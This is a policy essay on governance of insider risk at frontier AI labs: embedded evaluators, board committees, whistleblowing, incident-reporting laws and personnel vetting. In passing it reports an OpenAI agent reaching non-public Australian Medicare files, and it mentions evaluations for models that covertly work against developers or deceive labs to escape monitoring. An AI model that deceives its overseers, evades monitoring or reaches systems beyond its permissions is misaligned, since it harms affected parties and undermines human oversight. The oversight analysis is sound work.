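Anthropic appointed its first evaluator within a week. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and said that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In October Anthropic added a team from METR, and *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also listed SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit. OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded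 assessments*.

| Lab | Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture | Attacks on models, alignment and safeguards | Anthropic pays; access like an employee's |
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff; Anthropic can't block publication |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months; conversations with approved staff |
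| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run; monitoring | Access agreed for the chosen run |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Model internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Alignment tests after training | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |

None of these descriptions mentions staff approvals, access to the weights or tamper-evident logs. Apollo will see training data and records of changes to training, so it could discover tampering by chance, but its task is to find out whether the models themselves are subversive. Anthropic's terms are broader. The company says embedded evaluators can verify that it keeps its safety commitments, and METR may report on safety practices in general. Either evaluator could therefore examine the two-person rule for weights, though neither appears to have announced that it will.

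METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest so far. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in large banks, but METR is there by invitation and lacks those inspectors' legal powers.

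METR has already shown that an evaluator can publicly disagree with Anthropic, at least partly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then. The review concerned AI systems that speed up AI research, so it offers no evidence about insider controls.

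OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the group's access as "not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI approves the participating Transluce staff and can request redactions. It also bans publishing results about internal-only models, which matters for insider risk because those are the models that Stix and colleagues worry about. Transluce will still give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and may say publicly whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

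Restrictions on talking to staff would seriously hinder an audit of approvals, since engineers know which bypasses their colleagues use. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees outside an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This might deter an engineer from reporting a manager's improper request. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, also complained to NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation.

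Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme falls short of what Altman promised in September.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is reasonable for insider controls, because publishing a working bypass would help a thief. The delay should have a fixed limit, and the auditor should tell the board about any bypass at once.

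### Whether these evaluators are independent

On the day Anthropic announced its Accenture partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. They wrote that evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on their findings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported the letter and Anthropic's statement that it would fund Accenture's work directly for now. Anthropic said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

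Accenture would struggle to meet the condition on other business. It agreed in 2025 to train 30,000 people on Claude to help its clients use AI, and later launched a security product that runs on Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. Like Arthur Andersen at Enron, Accenture could lose other business as well as the evaluation contract if it displeased Anthropic.

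METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though it says companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and free use of their models. The Straits Times reported that critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

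An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the lab to renew its access. A lab could reduce the pressure this creates by giving the board, rather than the chief executive, the power to end an evaluator's access, and by requiring the board to publish its reasons. The same rule could cover the approval of individual evaluators. OpenAI has good reason to screen outsiders for security risks, but screening could also keep out its toughest critics, so the board should publish how many it rejects.

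## Informing the board and the government

An auditor who finds that executives have bypassed the two-person rule has to tell someone who can stop them. Reporting only to the chief executive does not work if the chief executive ordered the bypass. Refused approvals and log alarms raise the same problem, because even accurate records offer no protection if the person misusing the system can dismiss everyone who reads them.

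Two of the proposals ask labs to inform people whom the chief executive doesn't control. Forethought wants developers to share what their models can do, what rules the models follow and how the company uses its computing power, which any secret project would need. Stix and colleagues would give detailed information to an overseeing board, to the staff who use a model and to selected government agencies. The public would get only an outline, partly because details of a lab's most capable model could lead its rivals to race.

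### Who should learn what, and how soon

The contents of this sample schedule mostly follow those two proposals. The deadlines are invented.

| Who | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee | An executive's attempt to override a refusal, a change to the approval rules, a gap in the log | The same day |
| Board committee | Totals of refused, bypassed and emergency approvals, and who used unrestricted models | Every month |
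| Board committee and government agencies | A new model's capabilities, its test results and the planned internal use | Before staff start using it |
| Government agencies | Theft of weights, tampering, or an AI agent's break-in at another organization | Within 72 hours, with later updates |
| Staff with access to an internal model | What the model can do and who may use it for what | When they get access |
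| All staff and the public | The approval rules and the committee's members | Before any change takes effect |

The urgent notices should not pass through the chief executive's office. Software can send them to the committee's chair and the outside auditor at the same time and log the delivery. The monthly report should arrive even when every total is zero, so that the committee has reason to ask questions if a report is missing.

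Many boards meet about four times a year. If directors learned of problems only at those meetings, they would hear about them an average of about 45 days after they occurred. Sending directors every entry would give them too much detail, since a lab with 300 uses of emergency access and 500 grants of access to unrestricted models in a year would have about 15 entries a week to report. Directors need the totals, the heaviest users and the full record of any case in which someone overrode a refusal.

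Stix and colleagues propose giving employees who use an internal model a system card, a document that describes what the model can do and how the lab tested it. They point out that these employees may not know all the model's dangerous capabilities or how the company plans to apply it elsewhere. An engineer who doesn't know that a model can break into computers has little reason to wonder why an executive wants a private copy.

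Stix and colleagues propose that government agencies also receive the test results, the list of who may use the model and the safety case. They would treat anything that invalidates the safety case as an incident. If a lab's case depends on the claim that nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval, staff who found a way around that approval would have to report it, even if nobody had used it to steal the weights.

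The agency and the lab would also write an emergency plan in advance, so that officials wouldn't have to work out during a crisis who is responsible. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer labs benefits in return, such as physical protection for data centres or reliable electricity. Companies would still share the information voluntarily under this proposal, so a lab that saw no benefit could stop.

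### Whether a board can act on what it learns

Stix and colleagues propose an overseeing board that would decide whether staff could use each new model at all, after a technical team inside the company had tested it. The board would also write the rules on access, review usage and order checks of staff permissions after a near miss. It could ask outside experts for advice.

The company could appoint independent experts to this board because they would have fewer conflicts of interest than employees. Once the models affected national security, government officials could take the seats instead. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that an external board may fail if others can overrule or disband it, citing OpenAI's former board as evidence.

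The board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI had more formal power than most, and its independent directors held no shares in the company. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

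Altman's dismissal is imperfect evidence about safety oversight. OpenAI's new board hired a law firm to review it and published a summary in March 2024, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or security. The lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but in a hurry and without a full inquiry. Helen Toner, a director who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that she and her colleagues learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

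On either account, the directors could legally dismiss the chief executive but could not make the decision last. They had shown employees no evidence, and many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A log entry showing that an executive copied a model after two signers had refused would have given the staff something to check, though it might not have persuaded people with that much money at stake.

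Dismissing a chief executive harms a company so much that the executive can expect directors to avoid it. A committee therefore needs lesser powers that it can use early, such as suspending an executive's accounts, blocking a release or hiring its own investigators. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained similar commitments when OpenAI restructured in 2025. OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the committee's chair does not sit on the board of the business. There appears to be no public case of the committee halting a release against the chief executive's wishes.

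Some boards lack the power to remove the chief executive, which OpenAI's directors had in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. A committee there can advise him or resign in public, but it can't remove him.

Directors also need enough technical skill to understand what they read. With its own small technical staff and direct access to the log, the committee would not have to rely on the chief executive's engineers. Someone judging a lab could ask a committee member which request a signer last refused, and why. A director who can't answer probably sees only summaries that management wrote.

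### The board committee in the White House Accord

Six companies have promised to set up a committee of this general kind. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

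*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a one-page accord with four layers of controls. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and prevents them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outsider assesses it again. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the fourth layer, an "independent committee of the board of directors" that receives reports from all these people and ensures the company fixes any problems.

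The committee would hear from the outside auditor directly, so management could not filter the findings. But the four layers deal with how models behave. They don't mention an engineer who steals weights or an executive who bypasses an approval, and they don't require a report to the government. The clause on the committee also sets no test of independence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

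Officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" for the board committee to meet by the January date to review compliance.

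Managers at a company without such a committee yet could therefore choose the auditor a month before the committee first meets. For audits of company accounts, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives that choice to the board's audit committee. A lab could avoid the problem by letting the new committee confirm or replace the auditor at its first meeting.

The signatories accept in the text that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Until then, a company can miss a promised date without breaking any rule.

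### Channels for staff who see a violation

A committee learns only what the software and reports show it, but staff often know more because they hear colleagues complain about a bypass or receive an improper request themselves. Stix and colleagues propose an anonymous reporting service, run by an independent third party, that would pass reports to the overseeing board and, where necessary, to government agencies. The company would face penalties for retaliating against people who report, including by demoting them or creating a hostile workplace. The same protection would cover outside evaluators.

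Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has described what can happen without such protection. He said in 2024 that the company gave him a formal warning for sending board members a memo about weak security after an incident. OpenAI later dismissed him over an alleged leak. The company said the security concerns he raised, including to the board, did not lead to his departure. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but an employee who heard only his account might keep quiet.

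Anonymity is hard to preserve in a small group. If only six people knew that an executive had overruled a signer, the executive could guess who reported it, and a search of the log might show which of the six had opened the relevant file that week. The person reporting should therefore only have to give the outside service a date or log entry number, without copying any documents. The auditor can then retrieve the record along with many others. This also keeps the lab's secrets out of the report.

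California has the most specific rules on such channels. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously and to update the person who reported every month on the investigation. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, but not with any officer or director whom a report accuses, which directly addresses the case of an executive who misuses the system.

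The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer who notices an unexplained copy of the weights may not be covered, and a contractor may not be either. Other California law protects employees more broadly when they report illegal conduct, but breaking a company's own approval rule isn't necessarily illegal.

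A lab can close part of this gap itself by writing its two-person rule into the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from insiders, and failing to follow it can bring fines of up to $1 million per violation. An executive who breaks the rule may then put the company in breach of state law, and an employee who reports it would have a stronger claim to protection. The lab could later remove the rule, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

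In the European Union, employees can use a reporting tool that the European Commission's AI Office opened in November 2025. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

### What labs must report to governments

The same laws oblige companies to tell governments about serious incidents, but they differ in speed and in what they count.

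| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline after the lab learns of the incident | Theft of weights that injures nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not reportable |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably not reportable |
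| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Reportable within 5 days |

The last column matters most for insider controls. Under SB 53, accessing, altering or stealing a model's weights without authorization is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. An engineer could steal a complete copy of a frontier model, and the lab would not have to tell California unless the theft led to death or injury. New York's legislators took most of their definitions from California's law, so New York's shorter deadline probably does not fill this gap.

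SB 53 requires labs to report one kind of early warning, a model deceiving the lab to escape monitoring. The duty applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law does not require labs to report a person who deceives them in the same way.

California also receives information about models that a lab uses only internally. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. The state learns how the company judges its own risks, but not which executives have used an unrestricted model or how often anyone bypassed an approval.

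Under this law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chief executive who used a private model to plan a political campaign would fall well short of that threshold, although Forethought worries about this kind of advantage.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting deadlines. Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a death within ten. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident.

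It is less clear whether EU law applies to models that never leave the lab. Stix and colleagues argue that it could, because the AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. However, a passage in the Act's preamble appears to exempt systems built and used solely for scientific research, which might include a model that does a lab's AI research. Stix and colleagues reply that, under EU case law, a preamble cannot override the binding articles. Their reading is plausible, but a lab that wanted to keep an internal model secret could still cite the preamble in court.

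### Twelve weeks before Australia was told

One incident in 2026 shows how long a government can go uninformed when labs have no binding duty to report. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Even 10 days would have missed a 72-hour deadline, and OpenAI would have met California's 15-day limit only if it had made the discovery in the last few days of August.

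A stricter deadline would have shortened only the delay after the company learned of the incident, because each law's deadline runs from that point. More than half of the delay came before it. To shorten that part, a lab has to compare its agents' network traffic daily with the destinations they were allowed to reach. But companies have an incentive to check less often, because they would then learn of fewer incidents and have less to report. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring the report to state when the incident happened, when the monitoring should have caught it and when someone noticed.

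The report might also have gone to the wrong place, because SB 53 directs reports to California officials, who have no duty to alert a foreign government. The incident may not even have met the law's definition. The Australian agency that ran the files most urgently needed to know, since it could have closed the opening and checked whether anyone else had used it. A lab's own policy should therefore require it to notify the owner of the affected system first, before any regulator.

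### Sharing warnings before harm occurs

Incident reports reach governments after something has gone wrong. Banerjee and Aarne propose an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the US Department of Homeland Security, through which frontier labs and national security agencies could exchange threat intelligence earlier. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan also called for such a center.

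Other industries have used this approach since the late 1990s. US banks share details of attacks through their own center, often without naming the bank attacked, so that the others can look for the same signs. An AI center could do the same for attempts to poison training data. If one lab found planted documents that had passed its filters, the others could search their own datasets for them before their next training run.

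The government would also pass information to the labs. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign service was approaching engineers who work as weight custodians, while each lab might see only one odd message to one employee. The agency would have to describe how the service approaches people without revealing how it knew, which often makes such warnings vague.

The center would do little about misconduct by a lab's leaders, because members decide what to share and a chief executive is unlikely to volunteer evidence of their own misconduct. Rival companies may also hold back details that reveal how they train their models. Banerjee and Aarne's proposal is therefore suited to attacks that labs and the government both want to stop, including those by spies on a lab's staff.

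### Keeping the government's knowledge from becoming exclusive

Telling the government about a lab's most capable models also creates a danger, because officials who know what a model can do, and can use it before anyone else, gain an advantage over their political opponents. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, the lead researcher of Forethought's report, gave this advantage as one reason AI makes it easier for a head of state to dismantle checks on power. The leader's circle could get strategic advice from powerful AI while denying it to opponents. It could also replace officials who might refuse improper orders.

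Recent US policy gives the objection some force. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had set 90 days. Early access has a sound defensive purpose, because operators can repair weaknesses before attackers get the same model, but it also gives one branch of government a month in which its rivals have nothing comparable.

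The framework for carrying out the order was not public either. In September a group of organizations urged the president to release it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access. Publishing the framework would let outsiders see which officials get access and what they may do with it, without revealing any lab's secrets.

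Forethought recommends that labs share their capabilities with several independent stakeholders, so that no small group has exclusive access, and that governments build technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature. If a president's staff received early access to a model, the relevant congressional committees, including their opposition members, would get it the same day.

US intelligence oversight shows why the expertise matters. The president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight members of Congress. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, received a similarly restricted briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme. He wrote to the vice-president that he could not properly evaluate it because secrecy rules barred him from consulting staff or lawyers. A legislator who receives a model's test results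 without anyone to explain them would be in much the same position.

Each recipient of a warning should also know who else received it. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explained in the interview that a minority of an army can carry out a coup if the other soldiers each believe that everyone else has accepted it. Officials warned separately and in secret may likewise stay silent because each assumes the others don't know or don't object. A lab can prevent this by listing every recipient on the notice.

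Every extra recipient adds a chance of a leak. If each of five bodies had a 2 percent chance of leaking each year, there would be nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one did. Labs can limit the damage from a leak by sending descriptions of capabilities and incidents, which are enough for oversight, and leaving out training methods. Bodies that need to try a model can use a narrow interface like the one researchers use, without receiving the weights.

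## Vetting the people who hold the approvals

Approvals, logs and reports depend on the people who handle them, so a lab also has to vet those people before they start a sensitive job and while they hold it.

Vetting reduces risk more when approval requires a quorum than when one person can act alone. In the earlier illustration, a pool of ten approvers had about a 0.4 percent chance of including at least two corrupt people. If vetting kept out half of the corrupt candidates, the chance would fall to about 0.1 percent, because two would have to get through. If it kept out 90 percent, the chance would fall below 0.005 percent. These figures assume that the corrupt candidates are unconnected, but an intelligence service that recruits two employees can coach both to pass the same checks.

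### How the US military vets its nuclear staff

RAND recommends that labs model their vetting of people with direct access to weights on the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which the US military has run for nuclear duties since the early 1960s. The current rules are in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), last amended in 2022.

Officials first rank the jobs. A critical position, such as one on a missile crew, combines access to the weapons with the technical knowledge to misuse them. A controlled position, such as driving a transport vehicle, involves access without that knowledge. Cooks and clerks are outside the programme. Critical positions require a Top Secret clearance and controlled ones a Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). Commanders must keep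 the number of positions to a minimum and review the list every year. In a lab, a custodian of the model weights would hold a critical position, and a technician who repairs the servers might hold a controlled one.

A certifying official then judges each candidate by reading the background investigation and personnel file, getting a medical opinion based on health records, and interviewing the candidate in person. Candidates also take a drug test, and some people in nuclear command and control face random lie-detector tests.

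The checks continue after certification. Officials must observe members' behaviour frequently, and investigators repeat the background check every five years. Members agree to let officials see their medical, police and credit records, and must report anything that might make them or a colleague unreliable. If nobody can routinely observe a member at work, the official must compensate with measures such as extra interviews, credit checks and drug tests. A lab would have the same problem with remote staff.

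Under the US Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program, an official who doubts someone's reliability can suspend them for three months at a time, up to a year, without starting permanent removal. For permanent removal, the official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a second official must review the decision. People can sometimes return, for example after treatment for an alcohol problem and a year of aftercare. According to GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, removal is not a punishment and is separate from any disciplinary action.

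The manual also lets a medical officer tell the certifying official to suspend a service member from nuclear duties without giving the reason, if the member has confidentially reported a sexual assault and needs to step back. A lab could handle all medical matters this way, so that managers learn only whether someone should stop approving requests for a while.

Under one rule, someone whose background investigation is unfinished can get interim certification, but two people with interim certification may not form a two-person team. A fast-growing lab could build this rule into its approval software so that two recent hires could not count toward the same quorum.

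### What the programme caught and missed

*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) compiles the programme's yearly figures. In 1975 the programme covered 119,625 people and permanently removed 5,128 (4.3 percent). In 1990 it covered 66,510 and removed 1,900 (2.9 percent). It made about 66,000 removals over the 16 years, 30 percent for drug abuse, 20 percent for unsuitable mental, physical or character traits, and 16 percent for courts martial and similar misconduct. There was no separate category for spying.

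Abrams concluded that at least 1,900 unstable people were serving in the nuclear forces at any one time. But that figure counts people officials removed over a year, some of them for a poor attitude, so it can't show how many unstable people remained. It also can't show how much harm the programme prevented, because nobody knows what the removed people would have done.

Failures of vetting are easier to document. Between January 1989 and January 1990, four certified men with links to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State killed others or themselves. A marine shot himself on guard duty at the base. A technician who helped control a submarine's missiles murdered an elderly couple. A reserve commander who had once led a submarine group at Bangor stabbed two people to death, and another missile technician killed three people and then himself. Recent reviews had found nothing that might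 have disqualified any of them.

In two of these cases, colleagues had seen warning signs. They knew that the second technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin. The marine had talked about killing himself, and his fellow servicemen told investigators that he was always joking. Nobody passed this on to the officials who could have suspended the men. A Pentagon official told GAO that reports from peers rarely alerted supervisors to a problem.

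The pattern seems similar in civilian cases. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of stealing data. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Hindsight probably inflates this figure, since colleagues search their memories after an arrest and plenty of honest employees also behave oddly.

GAO found weaknesses in the screening too. At one site, 6 of the 54 personnel files it read showed drug use before military service, and the files did not explain why officials had accepted these people. GAO visited only four sites, so its findings are weak evidence about the programme as a whole. The department responded with a draft rule that failing to report a colleague's unreliable behaviour might cast doubt on a person's own reliability. This gives people a reason to speak up, but may also lead them to report trivial matters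 to protect themselves.

### What RAND proposes for labs

RAND has published two sets of personnel measures, both arranged by security level. Its 2024 study covers the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques and know-how behind the models. Approvals can't protect what engineers remember, so trust in the employee matters more for protecting this knowledge than for protecting weights.

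| Level | To protect weights (2024) | To protect know-how (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Background checks on all staff; extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights or sensitive systems | Screening of new hires in relevant jobs; software that flags unusual behaviour; spot checks of desks and devices |
| 4 | A PRP-style programme for people with direct access to weights; occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors | Approval for foreign travel; disclosure of relationships that could expose staff to pressure; compulsory holidays and job rotation |
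| 5 | Bodyguards and counterintelligence support for executives and people who handle sensitive material | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent check; no remote work; possibly living on site |

At level 3, RAND's 2024 study recommends an insider threat programme, a standing effort to notice employees who may be about to do harm and intervene early. The programme would train staff to recognize and report suspicious behaviour and warn them that the company will prosecute tampering. The study also recommends screening people with access to weights ten times as often as the military reinvestigates people who handle nuclear weapons, but doesn't specify what the screening would include.

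The integrity tests at level 4 can be questionnaires about honesty or staged opportunities to misbehave. RAND considers it unclear how well they predict misconduct, but notes that some kinds have deterred it.

Banks have long required staff to take holidays, because a fraud that needs daily attention tends to surface when someone else does the job for two weeks. A custodian hiding unauthorized copies of a model would run the same risk, provided the lab blocked their access during the holiday.

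Also at level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would let a security team combine building-entry records, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of staff messages to look for departures from each person's normal pattern. This is the most intrusive measure on either list short of living on site. They doubt that even level 4 would reliably detect an agent planted by a foreign state. They rely mainly on compartmentalising know-how so that no employee learns all of it, and regard the cleared staff of level 5 as a more direct but still imperfect defence.

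These measures rest on expert judgement. The 2026 study drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 20 participants, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and recruitment by spies were primary risks, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the damage to productivity and company culture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that may need level 4 or 5 to start building vetting programmes early because they take a long time to set up.

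### What a flag can justify

Malicious insiders are rare, so even very good screening mostly flags honest people. Suppose a lab employs 5,000 people, 5 of whom are malicious, and its screening flags 90 percent of the malicious employees and 5 percent of the honest ones. It would flag about 250 honest employees and 4 or 5 malicious ones.

| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 or 5 | about 250 |
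| Not flagged | 0 or 1 | about 4,745 |
| Total | 5 | 4,995 |

A flagged employee therefore has less than a 2 percent chance of being malicious. If the lab dismissed everyone it flagged, it would lose about 55 honest people for each malicious one.

The US National Research Council made a similar calculation in 2003, when it reviewed the use of lie detectors to screen government staff. Among 10,000 employees including 10 spies, a test sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies would also fail about 1,600 honest people. Adjusting the test to fail only about 40 honest people would let 8 of the 10 spies pass.

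A flag can justify a discreet review by someone who does not manage the employee. At 20 hours each, 250 reviews would take about 5,000 hours, or a year's work for two and a half people. The reviewer should look for a different kind of evidence from the first check. If a second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave about 4 malicious people and 12 honest ones under suspicion. In practice the mistakes often overlap. If the first check flagged someone for frequent trips to see family abroad, a second check that also counts foreign travel would add nothing.

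Even after two such checks, three out of four suspects would be honest, so a lab should dismiss someone only on evidence of something they did, such as a log entry for an unapproved copy. Investigators can use screening results to decide whose entries to read first.

The lab can reduce the number of false alarms by limiting intensive screening to fewer people. Among the 170 people whom RAND's caps would allow to access the weights, a 5 percent error rate would produce eight or nine false alarms per round of screening, few enough for the lab to have a careful conversation with each person flagged.

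A lab can act on weaker evidence when it chooses approvers. It may need only ten weight custodians out of 5,000 employees, so it can give the job to someone else without deciding whether a flagged candidate is dangerous. The PRP works this way, so it can remove thousands of people a year without proving they would have caused harm. But a lab has to keep the person's pay, seniority and prospects intact. If losing custodian status ended a career, staff would conceal their debts or drinking, and colleagues who liked them would keep quiet.

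### Contractors

A lab's own vetting may not cover its contractors' staff. The reported breach of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, for example, went through a contractor's access. If the contractor shared the login, vetting might have helped, as might a physical security key that only one person could hold. A background check on the contractor would have made no difference if someone stole the login.

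At SL3, RAND would require any supplier whose staff or services could reach sensitive material to match the lab's security. It would also bar outside services from accessing the weights, and at SL4 it would extend this ban to all third parties. The ban would not have covered the reported breach, which involved use of the model.

Military practice gives the customer more control. The Department of Defense writes the PRP's requirements into its contracts. When officials remove a contractor's employee from the programme, they tell the contractor that the person may no longer do nuclear work, and the contractor has no say in the decision. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program*, a related scheme, covers the department's own employees and those of its contractors and subcontractors. Private companies run most of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, so the scheme is a working example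 of the state vetting private staff.

Government vetting is fallible too. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance, and the US Justice Department later accused USIS, the private company that had reinvestigated him in 2011, of submitting hundreds of thousands of unfinished background checks to the government as complete. A lab that buys background checks should therefore repeat a sample of them through a different supplier.

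### What a private company may ask

A US company can get security clearances for its staff only if a government agency sponsors them, normally because a contract involves classified information. Foreign nationals generally don't qualify.

Employment law would also limit other parts of the PRP. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors. The Americans with Disabilities Act largely limits medical questions to those necessary for the job, so a lab could not routinely read its custodians' health records. A lab that copied the PRP on its own could still use interviews, observation, peer reports and suspensions, but it would lack most of the records that officials use to check what people tell them.

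The rule that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose at level 5 would be even harder to adopt. It would restrict the most sensitive know-how to people cleared by one country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. US law generally forbids employers from rejecting people for their national origin and, in many cases, their citizenship. It makes an exception when a federal statute or presidential order sets a security requirement for the job, but a lab's own policy would not qualify. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it refused to hire refugees and people with asylum. SpaceX had cited export rules to justify its hiring practices. The department dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided how far such rules excuse an employer.

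Excluding foreigners would also exclude many of a lab's researchers. MacroPolo, a US think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading 2022 AI conference. Among the top researchers working at US institutions, about 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Some of the first group have since become US citizens, but a citizenship rule would still exclude a large share of the field. It would also miss some of the worst offenders, such as Aldrich Ames, an American-born CIA officer who sold the agency's secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two lie-detector tests during that time.

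Congress could apply a vetting scheme like the Department of Energy's to certain jobs at frontier labs, such as weight custodian. That would give labs access to government files and a firmer legal basis for refusing someone a job. It would also let officials decide who holds approval authority at a lab, and an administration could use that power to exclude its critics. A right to an independent appeal would offer some protection.

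### The people at the top

Screeners look for debts, addiction, foreign contacts and grievances, but a founder who wants power may have none of these. The PRP's requirements include dependability, emotional stability, sound judgement and allegiance to the United States. A chief executive planning the kind of takeover that Forethought describes might meet every requirement except allegiance, and would not admit to lacking it.

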